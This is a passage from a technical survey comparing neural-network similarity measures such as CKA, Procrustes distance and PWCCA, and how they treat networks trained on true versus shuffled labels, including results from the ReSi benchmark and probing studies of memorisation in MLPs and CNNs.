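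In the other track, entrants chose the 20 models with the highest average CKA. The winning entry, *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, reached 0.7587 with mostly small CNNs, compared with 0.5557 for the organisers' baseline. The paper reports an initial expectation that Vision Transformers would win, but in its trials an all-transformer set scored 0.49 and 0.39, while the small CNNs scored 0.68 and 0.65. It suggests that limited capacity forces models into similar solutions. However, the chosen set includes VGG11, which has more than 100 million weights in its standard form. A rival entry, *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, reached 0.7294 and attributed the alignment to models sharing an architecture family. Neither entry varied capacity while holding the architecture fixed.

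Kornblith and colleagues found similar CKA values within single classes and across all classes. This also limits the argument, because the values should differ if categories explained most of the similarity. However, their networks differed only in random initialisation, whereas the competition's models varied widely, so categories may account for more of the similarity among the competition's models.

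Shared categories can also raise CKA near the output between two networks that have fitted the same shuffled labels, at least on the training images. But a generalising and a memorising network group the same images by unrelated labels. For ten equally large classes and 50,000 images, the permutation formula gives an expected CKA of $9/49{,}999$, or about 0.0002, between the two groupings. Category structure therefore cannot explain the high scores between generalising and memorising networks in the early layers, and the similarity of the inputs is a better explanation.

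### Large-scale geometry and useful controls

Much of this sensitivity arises because linear CKA is meant to measure the large-scale arrangement of the images. This also lets it give stable values with fewer images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 ImageNet images, while RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance needed 30,000, because it measures fine detail, which depends more on which images are in the sample.

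CKA's emphasis on strong directions does not always change the conclusion. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared debiased CKA with representational similarity analysis (RSA), an older method that correlates two tables of distances between inputs. CKA gave relatively higher scores to a brain area involved in object recognition and lower ones to early visual areas, but the two measures correlated at 0.91 across brain areas and showed the same two pathways. Replacing CKA with RSA would not solve the category problem. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, from an earlier Re-Align workshop, argues that two systems that classify objects can easily obtain high RSA scores.

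Davari and colleagues write that they did not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA, and that many applications may never involve the changes they studied. They urge the most caution when the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, and they recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance. That advice would have helped in the eight-image example, where CCA and Procrustes distance both detected the missing label features.

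Researchers who train networks on true and shuffled labels can use an untrained network of the same design as a baseline at each layer. If the generalising network's CKA with the memorising network is no higher than its CKA with the untrained one, CKA gives no evidence that the two trained networks learned anything in common at that layer. Comparing images within one true class removes the category signal from the generalising network but not from the memorising one, whose shuffled classes still divide those images. Removing both signals requires subtracting the means of the true and shuffled classes from each layer's activations, or comparing images that share both labels.

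## Benchmarks that test similarity measures on known differences

Researchers can learn little about a memorising network from a similarity score unless they know which differences the index detects. They can test this by applying the index to networks that differ in a known way. They may measure the difference in the networks' behaviour, such as a gap in accuracy, or create it by training the networks differently. The layer-matching test used depth as the known difference, but all its networks had learned the true labels.

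### Sensitivity and specificity

In 2021, Ding and colleagues tested linear CKA, PWCCA and the normalised Procrustes distance against two requirements from statistical testing. A measure should be sensitive, reacting to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring changes that don't.

Most of their activations came from BERT, a Transformer that processes text. Researchers first train BERT on a large body of general text (pretraining) and often train it further on one task (fine-tuning). The base version has 12 layers of 768 units.

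To test specificity, Ding and colleagues used five pairs of pretrained BERT networks that differed only in their random seed. Such networks behave much alike, so their corresponding layers should be close. Under PWCCA, however, a network's seventh layer was further from the other network's seventh layer than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better, placing the other network's seventh layer closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers only when they were at least four or five apart.

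PWCCA can fail here despite its 96.1% success rate in matching Transformer layers because the matching test compares layers only across networks. A match is correct if the right layer is the nearest, even when all the layers are distant. Ding and colleagues also compared distances across networks with distances within one network, and in that comparison the random seed had a larger effect than depth.

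### Deleting principal components

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues gradually deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the one with the least variance, and compared the reduced layer with the original. They used a probe to measure how well the reduced layer could still separate positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured distance between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the distance between the original and the same layer of a network with a different random seed.

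In BERT's last layer, the probe started at 80% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the change until only about 23 of the 768 components remained and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

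The definitions explain why. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, in descending order, and suppose that the first $k$ directions remain. Comparing the original layer $X$ with the reduced layer $X_k$ gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X_k)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}},\qquad d^2(X,X_k)=2-2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}},$$

where $d$ is the normalised Procrustes distance. Procrustes distance depends on the share of variance that remains. CKA depends on the share of squared variance, which the strongest directions dominate.

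Suppose the variances of the 768 directions fall off as $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on. Keeping the first 23 directions retains 52% of the variance but 97% of the squared variance. CKA is still 0.99, while the squared Procrustes distance has risen to 0.56, out of a maximum of 2. PWCCA changes even earlier because its weights grow roughly with the square root of the variance, which gives weak directions more influence.

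### Rank correlation with accuracy

The deletion test treats every difference between random seeds as noise, although some seeds produce better networks than others. Ding and colleagues therefore used measured differences in accuracy instead. They collected a set of layers, chose the one with the highest accuracy as a reference, and recorded every other layer's distance from the reference and the gap in accuracy between them. They computed the rank correlation between the distance and the accuracy gap. A value of 1 means that layers further from the reference always have larger accuracy gaps, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

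The table gives Spearman rank correlations. Rows marked "Probe" use the accuracy of a probe on the layer. The other rows use the whole network's out-of-distribution accuracy, which is its accuracy on data that differ from its training data. Values are averages where a test covers several layers or distortions.

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | Probe, matching answers to questions | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
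| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | Probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: deleted components and pretraining seed | Probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
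| CNN: layer and training seed | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| CNN: layer and training seed | Probe, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| CNN: training seed | Distorted CIFAR-10 images | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no values for the CNNs because their layers had more columns than there were images. It performed worst on the language tests that varied the layer, while CKA performed worst when components were deleted. Procrustes distance was never last in the six language tests and had the highest average (0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA). Its lead was small, and CKA was slightly ahead with the CNN probes.

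The test with misleading word overlap comes closest to a question about mechanism. It used 100 BERT networks fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary sentence pairs, but it ranged from 0 to almost 60% on pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first. A network that relies on shared words fails on these pairs. Ding and colleagues computed the distances on ordinary pairs only, yet all three measures partly predicted which networks would fail.

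CKA predicted much less well at the last layer than at the seventh. At the seventh layer its correlation was 0.658, about the same as for the other two measures. At the last layer it was 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes distance and 0.574 for PWCCA. Class separation can dominate CKA near the output and may have hidden weaker differences.

For the CNNs on distorted images, the correlations are too small for either CKA or Procrustes distance to predict which networks would do well. The 100 residual networks that Ding and colleagues trained had an average accuracy of 90.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, but they differed more on distorted images. The positive results also apply only to networks trained in the ordinary way, since Davari and colleagues could change CKA values almost however they liked with little loss of accuracy.

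An accuracy gap is also a poor standard for comparing two memorising networks. If both classify 10% of the test images correctly, the gap is zero even when they disagree on most images, so the benchmark would penalise a measure that rates them as far apart. Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate layer as their reference partly because inaccurate networks can make different mistakes. They did not test networks trained on shuffled labels but suggested them for future benchmarks.

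### The ReSi benchmark

A later benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), included such networks. It tested similarity measures on networks for images, text and graphs (sets of items with links between them). The revised version covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets.

Two of the benchmark's six tests compare similarity scores with the networks' behaviour. They use ten networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether pairs with lower similarity scores differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three tests create groups of networks by changing the training data, and check whether similarity scores are higher within groups than between them. Depending on the test, the groups differ in how many labels are random, how reliably an artificial cue gives away the class, or how strongly the training data were distorted. The last test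 checks whether similarity scores between layers of one network fall as the layers get further apart.

All the tests except the last use only the final hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues chose this layer because the network's predictions come directly from it, so they could use the predictions to check that training had produced the intended difference. Because the label test uses only this layer, it can't show at which depth memorising and generalising networks begin to differ.

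### Grouping networks by their shuffled labels

For the image networks, Klabunde and colleagues redrew 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training labels at random from all 100 classes. After checking the networks' accuracy, they kept three groups of five networks: one with true labels, one with 50% corruption and one with 75%. Including chance matches, about 51% of the labels in the 50% group and 26% in the 75% group were still true, so even the networks trained on the most corrupted labels had a real pattern to learn. The image test therefore contains no networks trained on fully random labels, although the benchmark's general description specifies them.

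The activations came from images that the networks had not seen in training. ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, provided 5,000 of these images. In their 2018 experiment, Morcos and colleagues had instead compared hidden layers on the training images.

Fifteen networks form 105 pairs, of which 30 are within a group and 75 between groups. The benchmark ranks all pairs from most to least similar by the index. At each within-group pair, it calculates the proportion of pairs down to that point that are within a group, and summarises these proportions as the area under the precision-recall curve. The score is 1 if every within-group pair ranks above every between-group pair. A random ranking scores about $30/105\approx0.29$.

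Scores between these values need careful interpretation. Suppose the five generalising networks are very similar to one another, while memorising networks are no closer to their own group than to any other, as in the 2018 result. The ten pairs of generalising networks then rank first and the other 95 pairs follow in random order, which gives a score of about 0.6.

An index can also score below 1 when it rates every network as most similar to the others in its own group. For example, the networks with 75% corruption might be more similar to one another than to any network outside their group, but less similar to one another than the generalising networks are to those with 50% corruption. The score would then be only 0.83, because the benchmark ranks all pairs together.

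The next table gives scores for one architecture from each domain. ResNet18, an 18-layer residual CNN, was trained on ImageNet100. BERT classified film reviews. GraphSAGE, a network for graphs, classified images on the photo site Flickr from their descriptions and links.

| Measure | ResNet18 | BERT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| SVCCA | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
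| PWCCA | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Linear regression | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, normalised | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Procrustes distance, not normalised | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Jaccard similarity | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Difference between distance tables | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Magnitude difference | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

Jaccard similarity measures how much two layers agree on each image's ten nearest neighbours. Aligned cosine similarity rotates one layer onto the other and then averages the cosine of the angle between the two layers' vectors for each input. The difference between distance tables measures how much the distances between all pairs of inputs differ from one layer to the other.

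On ResNet18, ten of the 24 measures, including linear CKA, scored 1.00. Small samples cannot explain this, since the chance level of uncorrected CKA is only about 0.1 with 512 units and 5,000 images. Under CKA, even the networks trained with 75% label corruption were more similar to one another than to networks from the other groups. This differs from the 2018 finding that memorising networks have no more in common with one another than with generalising ones, but the two results are compatible because the ReSi networks could still learn from the remaining true labels. The two comparisons also used different similarity indices and different images.

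PWCCA and the normalised Procrustes distance scored lower, at 0.81 and 0.72. Procrustes distance had been the most consistent measure in Ding and colleagues' language tests, so a measure that does well on one kind of known difference may do worse on another. CKA, which had a perfect score, did worse on finer differences. Among ten ResNet18 networks trained on true labels with different seeds, its rank correlation with the difference in predictions was only 0.30.

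### Other domains and architectures

The ranking does not hold outside images. CKA fell to 0.59 for BERT and 0.66 for GraphSAGE. For BERT, Jaccard similarity fell from a perfect score to close to chance, and PWCCA was no better than chance. Aligned cosine similarity, one of the worst measures for ResNet18, was the best for BERT.

The task also differs across these domains. The BERT groups had 0%, 75% and 100% random labels, and the random labels came from five new categories unrelated to the reviews, so networks in different groups had to separate different numbers of classes as well as memorise different amounts. The graph groups had 0%, 25% and 100% random labels, and each seed shuffled the labels differently. Two graph networks trained on fully random labels therefore had different labels to learn, which gives less reason to expect them to be similar.

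Normalisation also affected the results. Scaling both layers to the same overall size before computing Procrustes distance lowered its score on BERT from 0.86 to 0.49. The overall size of the activations, which CKA ignores, evidently carried information about the training labels.

Across all tests and architectures, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity was the best overall for images. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in every domain but first in none. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that no measure suits every purpose and that researchers should choose one by how well it performs on the kind of difference they want to study.

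The benchmark's image networks are Vision Transformers and CNNs from the ResNet and VGG families. None is an MLP, which is a large gap for a comparison of MLPs and CNNs. CKA's perfect score on ResNet18 therefore doesn't show that CKA would separate memorising from generalising MLPs. An MLP's final hidden layer could differ from ResNet18's in effective dimension or in the share of variance explained by class, and CKA depends on both.

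### Agreement with behaviour in pretrained image networks

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 image models, a more varied set that included CNNs, Transformers and untrained versions of four designs. On each of 20 datasets, they fitted a linear classifier to a late layer of every model, usually the one just before the output, and compared the classifiers' decisions on held-out images. The datasets included stylised pictures and silhouettes of familiar ImageNet classes, and new tasks such as recognising flowers.

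They then checked whether pairs of models with similar layers also made similar decisions. Procrustes distance agreed best with behaviour, with an average correlation of 0.70, followed by linear CKA at 0.66 and RSA at 0.53. Linear predictivity, a regression measure, averaged 0.30, and CCA averaged 0.22. CCA's low correlation supports Kornblith and colleagues' argument against its invariance.

Some of this agreement probably arises because trained and untrained models behave very differently and are therefore easy to tell apart. The three measures that agreed best with behaviour also separated these two groups most clearly. Bo and colleagues measured this separation with $d'$, the difference between average within-group and between-group similarity divided by their spread. It was 3.73 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for CCA. Correlations among the trained models alone would be a harder test.

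Grouping the networks by behaviour gave different results from grouping them by architecture. Soft matching, a measure that pairs up individual units, separated CNNs from Transformers best, with a $d'$ of 1.61, while the best behavioural measure reached only 0.61. A similarity measure can therefore detect a difference in architecture even when the networks' decisions hardly reveal it. A low similarity score between an MLP and a CNN could reflect their different architectures rather than a difference in how they generalise or memorise.

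### Different training and different mechanisms

A measure can pass the label test by detecting a difference in training without capturing how the networks use their inputs. Magnitude difference, one of the measures with a perfect score on ResNet18, is a clear example. It averages a layer's activations over all images, takes the length of the resulting vector, and compares that length between two networks. Shuffling the images in one of the activation matrices would not change the score, so the measure separated the three groups without comparing how two networks represent any particular image.

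The test with artificial cues comes closer to comparing the mechanisms networks use to classify images. Klabunde and colleagues added a small coloured dot to every training image. For one group of networks the dot's colour always matched the class, for another it matched in 75% of images, and for a third it was random. They then recorded activations on test images with randomly coloured dots, so that a network relying on the dot would represent the images differently from one relying on the object. On ResNet18, CKA and normalised Procrustes distance both scored 1.00. Magnitude difference scored 0.37, not far above chance, and SVCCA, which had been perfect on the label test, scored 0.55.

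This success depended on the researchers knowing the cue and separating it from the object in the test images. The score shows only that the groups differ, and the researchers know that the dot is responsible because they put it there. Nobody has planted a comparable cue in the networks trained on shuffled labels, so a low CKA between a memorising and a generalising network does not show what each computes.

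The label test also assumes that networks trained in the same way are alike inside. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what networks learn, and that two networks with identical behaviour may work differently. Whether memorising networks are alike inside is itself in dispute. If each one stores its labels in its own way, as Morcos and colleagues concluded, an index that correctly measures large differences between them will score lower. A high score on this benchmark therefore cannot show whether memorising networks share a mechanism.

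## MLPs and CNNs trained on shuffled labels

The ReSi benchmark included networks trained on partly shuffled labels, but none of its image networks was an MLP. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained both MLPs and CNNs on such labels. They fitted a probe to individual layers and tested whether it could recognise the true classes of new images better than the network did, but they did not compare the networks with one another. Alain and Bengio had earlier chosen not to probe memorising networks because they thought the measurements would be meaningless.

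### Two designs on the same datasets

The corruption degrees were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. With ten classes, a corruption degree of 80% changes about 72% of the labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained three copies of each network without dropout or other explicit regularisation, stopping each copy when it fitted at least 99% of the training labels or had made 500 passes over the data.

An MLP and a small CNN were each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, giving one matched MLP-CNN pair per dataset. The two networks in each pair differ in more than how their units connect.

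| | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Four fully connected layers of 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 units | Six convolutional layers with 16 to 64 filters, then three fully connected layers of 250 units |
| Parameters (CIFAR-10 version) | 5.7 million | 0.46 million |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight |
| Where the probe was applied | The pixels and every layer | The flattened output of the convolutional part and the layers after it |

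The other combinations, which have no MLP counterpart, are the same CNN on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), AlexNet on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

### The minimum-angle probe

The probe, which Ketha and Ramaswamy call the minimum angle subspace classifier (MASC), describes each class by a subspace of the layer's activation space. It works as follows:

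1. Collect the layer's activations for all training images that carry a given label, whether or not that label is true.
2. Add the negative of each activation vector, so that the set is centred on the origin.
3. Find the principal directions of this set and keep enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. They span the subspace for that label.
4. Repeat this for every label.
5. For a new image, project its activation vector onto each subspace and choose the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with the vector.

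If $\mathbf p^k_1,\mathbf p^k_2,\dots$ are the perpendicular unit directions kept for class $k$, the angle $\theta_k$ between an activation vector $x$ and the subspace satisfies

$$\cos^2\theta_k=\frac{\sum_j\langle x,\mathbf p^k_j\rangle^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The probe therefore chooses the class with the largest sum of squares. It uses only the shuffled labels that the network was trained on.

A short calculation shows why such a probe can tolerate so many wrong labels. Let $M_k$ be the average of $xx^{\mathsf T}$ over the images that truly belong to class $k$, and $\bar M$ the average over all images. With equally large classes and corruption degree $p$, the images labelled $k$ are a mixture. A share $1-p$ kept their true label, and the rest come from all classes alike. If the activations do not depend on the redrawn labels, the average over the images labelled $k$ is

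$$\hat M_k=(1-p)M_k+p\bar M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat M_k-\hat M_l=(1-p)(M_k-M_l).$$

Wrong labels shrink the differences between classes but do not change their direction. With enough images, a classifier that picked the class with the largest $x^{\mathsf T}\hat M_kx$ would therefore make the same choices at 80% corruption as at 0%. MASC keeps only the subspaces, so its choices can change, but it benefits from the same averaging. At 100% corruption the differences disappear, and both classifiers can only guess.

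The condition about activations holds for raw pixels and untrained networks, but only approximately for a memorising network, whose layers have adapted to the wrong labels. A probe can therefore beat a memorising network partly because it averages over thousands of images per class, while the network has learned to fit each label.

### Accuracy in the matched pairs

Ketha and Ramaswamy report their main gains relative to the network's own test accuracy. At 80% corruption, the best layer's probe outperformed the network by 159.93% for the MLP on MNIST and by 189.00% for the CNN on Fashion-MNIST. The datasets differ, so these figures can't be used to compare the architectures. Relative gains also depend heavily on how low the network's accuracy is. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, a relative gain of 14.16% was a difference of 0.10 percentage points.

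The next table gives test accuracy in percent, calculated from the accuracies and differences that Ketha and Ramaswamy report. The probe columns give the accuracy for the best layer. "Shuffled" means the probe used the network's own training labels, and "true" means the researchers gave it the true labels after training.

| Dataset and corruption | MLP, own output | MLP probe, shuffled | MLP probe, true | CNN, own output | CNN probe, shuffled | CNN probe, true |
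|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0% | 97.9 | – | – | 99.2 | – | – |
| MNIST, 20% | 87.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 | 87.5 | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| MNIST, 40% | 73.3 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 69.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| MNIST, 60% | 54.2 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 47.1 | 93.6 | 96.6 |
| MNIST, 80% | 32.1 | 83.4 | 95.8 | 28.3 | 85.2 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 56.4 | – | – | 75.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 48.6 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 62.5 |
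| CIFAR-10, 40% | 40.4 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 30.6 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 31.0 | 39.3 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 19.7 | 32.4 | 48.4 | 18.3 | 29.3 | 43.7 |

The layers of both architectures contain information about the true classes that the network's output does not reflect. The probe outperformed the network in every matched case. On MNIST, the two architectures gave very similar results.

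On CIFAR-10, the probe recovered a larger share of the accuracy lost to wrong labels for the MLP than for the CNN. At 40% corruption, the MLP's accuracy fell by 16.0 points, from 56.4% to 40.4%, and the probe recovered 9.9 of those points, or 61%. The CNN's accuracy fell by 28.8 points, and the probe recovered 2.9, or 10%. At 80% corruption, the probe recovered 35% of the loss for the MLP and 19% for the CNN.

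The probes with true labels show a similar contrast. When trained on clean labels, the CNN was almost 19 points more accurate than the MLP. At 40% label corruption, the best probed layers of the two networks gave equally accurate probes, and at higher corruption the MLP's best layer gave a more accurate probe than the CNN's.

The choice of optimiser probably doesn't explain this. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained the MLP with Adam, and at 40% corruption on CIFAR-10 its probe reached about 50%, compared with 35.6% for the network itself. But the CNN had a twelfth of the MLP's parameters, and nobody probed its convolutional layers before the flattened output. Those layers might still have contained the features that made the clean CNN more accurate.

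The comparison doesn't extend to fully random labels on CIFAR-10, because the CNN did not memorise them. At 100% corruption it fitted only 39.7% of its training labels, while the MLP trained with gradient descent fitted 99.99%.

### What an untrained network already provides

Probes can do well without any training of the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy repeated their tests on networks with random weights, whose own outputs were no better than chance. At corruption degrees above 20%, probes on these untrained networks also beat the outputs of the memorising networks. The calculation above explains how this is possible, since random layers largely preserve the similarities between images.

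The trained networks usually had at least one layer on which the probe did better than it did on an untrained network. The exceptions were the MLP on MNIST at 80% corruption, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80%, and the CNN on Fashion-MNIST at 100%. The MLP's gain of 159.93% is no evidence that training on the shuffled labels had improved its layers, because the probe did at least as well on an untrained MLP.

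When the probes used true labels, every trained network had at least one layer with higher probe accuracy than the same layer in an untrained network. This held even for networks trained on fully random labels, where the probe reached 95% on the last hidden layer of the MNIST MLP and 69% on the flattened layer of the Fashion-MNIST CNN. Learning random labels did not destroy the information about the true classes in either architecture, and in some layers it made that information easier for the probes to decode.

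### Wide layers and stored labels

The layers where the probe did best were at different depths in the two architectures. On MNIST at 80% corruption, the probe exceeded 80% accuracy on the MLP's later layers. In the CNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, it did well on the flattened layer, the earliest one probed, at several corruption levels. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy's 2026 follow-up, reports a simpler pattern, in which the best layer tended to be the widest. The MLP's widest layers are its last ones, with 2,048 units each, while the CNN's widest probed layer is the flattened one, with 576 units in the MNIST version and 1,024 in the CIFAR-10 version. On CIFAR-10 at low corruption, however, some of the CNN's narrower layers did better.

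The architectures differed more in a further test, in which Ketha and Ramaswamy used the best layer's probe to relabel the training images. The probe again used only the shuffled labels. The table shows the percentage of wrong training labels it corrected.

| Network | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 77.6 | 38.7 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| CNN, MNIST | 93.7 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 72.1 |
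| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 17.7 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 5.5 |

At 80% corruption on MNIST, the two probes had similar accuracy on test images, but the CNN's probe corrected nine times as many wrong labels on the training images. The MLP's probe misclassified almost all the mislabelled images and correctly classified almost all the others, so it was probably reproducing the shuffled labels. Training had apparently moved the MLP's training images towards their assigned classes in that layer, while new images stayed closer to their true classes. In the CNN's best layer, most mislabelled training images were still closest to their true class.

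This could be a difference between MLPs and CNNs or a difference in depth. The MLP's widest layers lie directly below the output, where the network must already have separated the shuffled classes. The CNN's flattened layer has three fully connected layers above it that could separate them. A fair test would give both networks the same fully connected layers at the top and probe them at the same positions.

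Ketha and Ramaswamy then trained the memorising networks further on the relabelled images. Test accuracy improved for the CNN on both datasets and for the MLP on MNIST. It improved only marginally for the MLP on CIFAR-10, as one would expect when the new labels were almost the same as the old ones.

### Fitting shuffled labels to generalising networks

Ketha and Ramaswamy also reversed the test. They fitted the probe to shuffled training labels, using networks already trained on the true ones. The networks had not been trained on the shuffled labels, so the probe could reproduce them only if the layers kept enough detail to tell individual images apart.

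The results differed more by dataset than by architecture. At 80% corruption, about 28% of the labels are still correct, so a generalising network that predicts the true class matches about 28% of the shuffled labels. The reported gains imply that the best probe matched about 29% of the shuffled labels for the MLP and 35% for the CNN on MNIST, and nearly 100% for the MLP and about 96% for the CNN on CIFAR-10.

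Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that good generalisation inhibits the ability to memorise, since both networks generalise much better on MNIST. Another possibility is that digits vary in fewer ways than photographs, which gives the probe fewer directions with which to separate individual images. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the dataset and the level of generalisation changed together.

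The reverse test shows that a probe can fit shuffled CIFAR-10 labels almost perfectly even when the network never learned them. The MLP probe's failure to correct CIFAR-10 labels in the relabelling test is therefore weak evidence that the network stored the shuffled labels in that layer. The MNIST result is stronger evidence, because probes on the generalising MLP could not fit shuffled digit labels.

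### Moving the information to the output

In a follow-up, Ketha and Ramaswamy tracked the probes throughout training, using an almost identical set of networks. A memorising network's accuracy on test images rises early in training, and in most of the MLPs and CNNs the probe's accuracy rose with it. The network's accuracy then fell steeply, while the accuracy of probes on the best layers fell less and settled at a higher level. The early layers of ResNet-18, which have 16,384 outputs each, behaved differently. At high corruption, the probe was more accurate on these layers before training began than the network ever was.

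The formula for the angle shows that MASC is a quadratic classifier, but the units of the next layer can only form weighted sums. The follow-up therefore tested a linear version, which keeps only the first principal direction for each label and flips its sign if the training images with that label have a negative average projection onto it. The probe calls the resulting vector $v_k$ and chooses the class with the largest $\langle x,v_k\rangle$. The linear probe was often better than MASC, especially at high corruption, so much of the information is available to a following layer. MASC was still better in several cases, including the early layers of ResNet-18 and some of the later layers of the MLPs.

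A linear probe on the last hidden layer has the same form as the network's output layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy could therefore replace the output weights with the vectors $v_k$ and set the biases to zero, which makes the network's predictions the same as the probe's. In most cases, doing this to networks in the later phase of training raised their accuracy on test images without any further training. ResNet-18 was the main exception, and at low corruption its accuracy fell.

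Replacing the output layer changes the network instead of only recording its activations. It shows that many memorising MLPs and CNNs would predict much better with the same hidden layers and a different output layer. The original output layer evidently did not use the last hidden layer in this way. Two memorising networks with equally good probes may still produce their shuffled labels in quite different ways.

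In a further experiment with one run per setting, Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the output weights after 40 passes over the data, then continued training on the shuffled labels for another 60. The CNNs trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST kept most of the improvement at low and moderate corruption. The CNN trained on CIFAR-10 soon returned to roughly the path it would have taken without the replacement, and the MLP trained on CIFAR-10 at 80% corruption ended up worse than it would have otherwise. The follow-up states that it is not yet clear how the results depend on architecture and dataset, and these mixed results support that.

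### First-layer weights

The weights show what training changed more directly than probes do. Maennel and colleagues proved in 2020 that training on random labels aligns the first layer's weights with the principal components of the data, for both fully connected and convolutional layers. The alignment appears in the average over many training runs, regardless of the number of classes, the learning rate or the design of the later layers. Those choices affect only how strongly the weights vary along each direction.

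In an experiment with small fully connected networks and synthetic data, as the variance of the data along a direction increased, the variance of the weights first increased and then decreased.

The result suggests that two wide networks trained in the same way on different random labels should have first layers with high CKA, whether they are MLPs or CNNs. The Gram matrix of a wide first layer before its non-linear step is approximately proportional to $X_0\Sigma_wX_0^{\mathsf T}$, where $X_0$ contains the inputs and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the weights. The two networks have the same $\Sigma_w$ on average, so their Gram matrices should be similar up to scale, to the extent that single wide networks follow this average.

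The proof requires labels to be independent of the inputs. With true labels, this nearly holds for the small patches that a CNN's filters receive, but not for the whole images that an MLP's units receive. The argument therefore predicts similar first layers in memorising and generalising CNNs, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of MLPs.

### Rank and alignment of the middle layers

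In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) compared the weights of deeper layers in an MLP, a VGG network and an LSTM (which processes sequences step by step) after training on true and random labels. Yunis trained all three at a constant learning rate to avoid confusing the effect of the labels with that of a changing rate.

Yunis measured the effective rank of each weight matrix using its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches different input directions. Yunis scaled these values to sum to 1, calculated their entropy and divided it by the largest possible rank. The result is low if a few directions dominate. A second measurement compared neighbouring layers by pairing the ten strongest output directions of one layer with the corresponding ten input directions of the next and averaging the absolute inner products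 of the pairs. A high value means that the next layer responds most strongly to the directions in which the previous layer's output is strongest.

The MLP reached zero training error with both true and random labels, but its middle layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels. Neighbouring middle layers also became aligned and stayed aligned with true labels, while with random labels the alignment appeared early and then disappeared. The VGG network and the LSTM showed the same pattern less clearly, and the LSTM did not fit the random labels perfectly.

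The effect therefore has the same direction in the MLP and the CNN, but its size may depend on the architecture. The weaker effect in VGG is hard to interpret because the networks also differ in depth and layer sizes, and a convolutional layer's weights do not form a single matrix as an MLP layer's do. Yunis suggests that true classes have a shared structure that a few strong directions can represent.

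Similarly, Ketha and Ramaswamy found that the number of directions needed to explain 99% of the variance in each class's activations increased with the corruption degree, even when they grouped the images by true class. This is another reason to use debiased CKA when comparing memorising networks.

Low rank and stable alignment give more information about how one layer uses another than a similarity score does. But weights of the same rank can implement many different computations, so although these measurements can distinguish memorising networks from generalising ones, they don't show what either computes.

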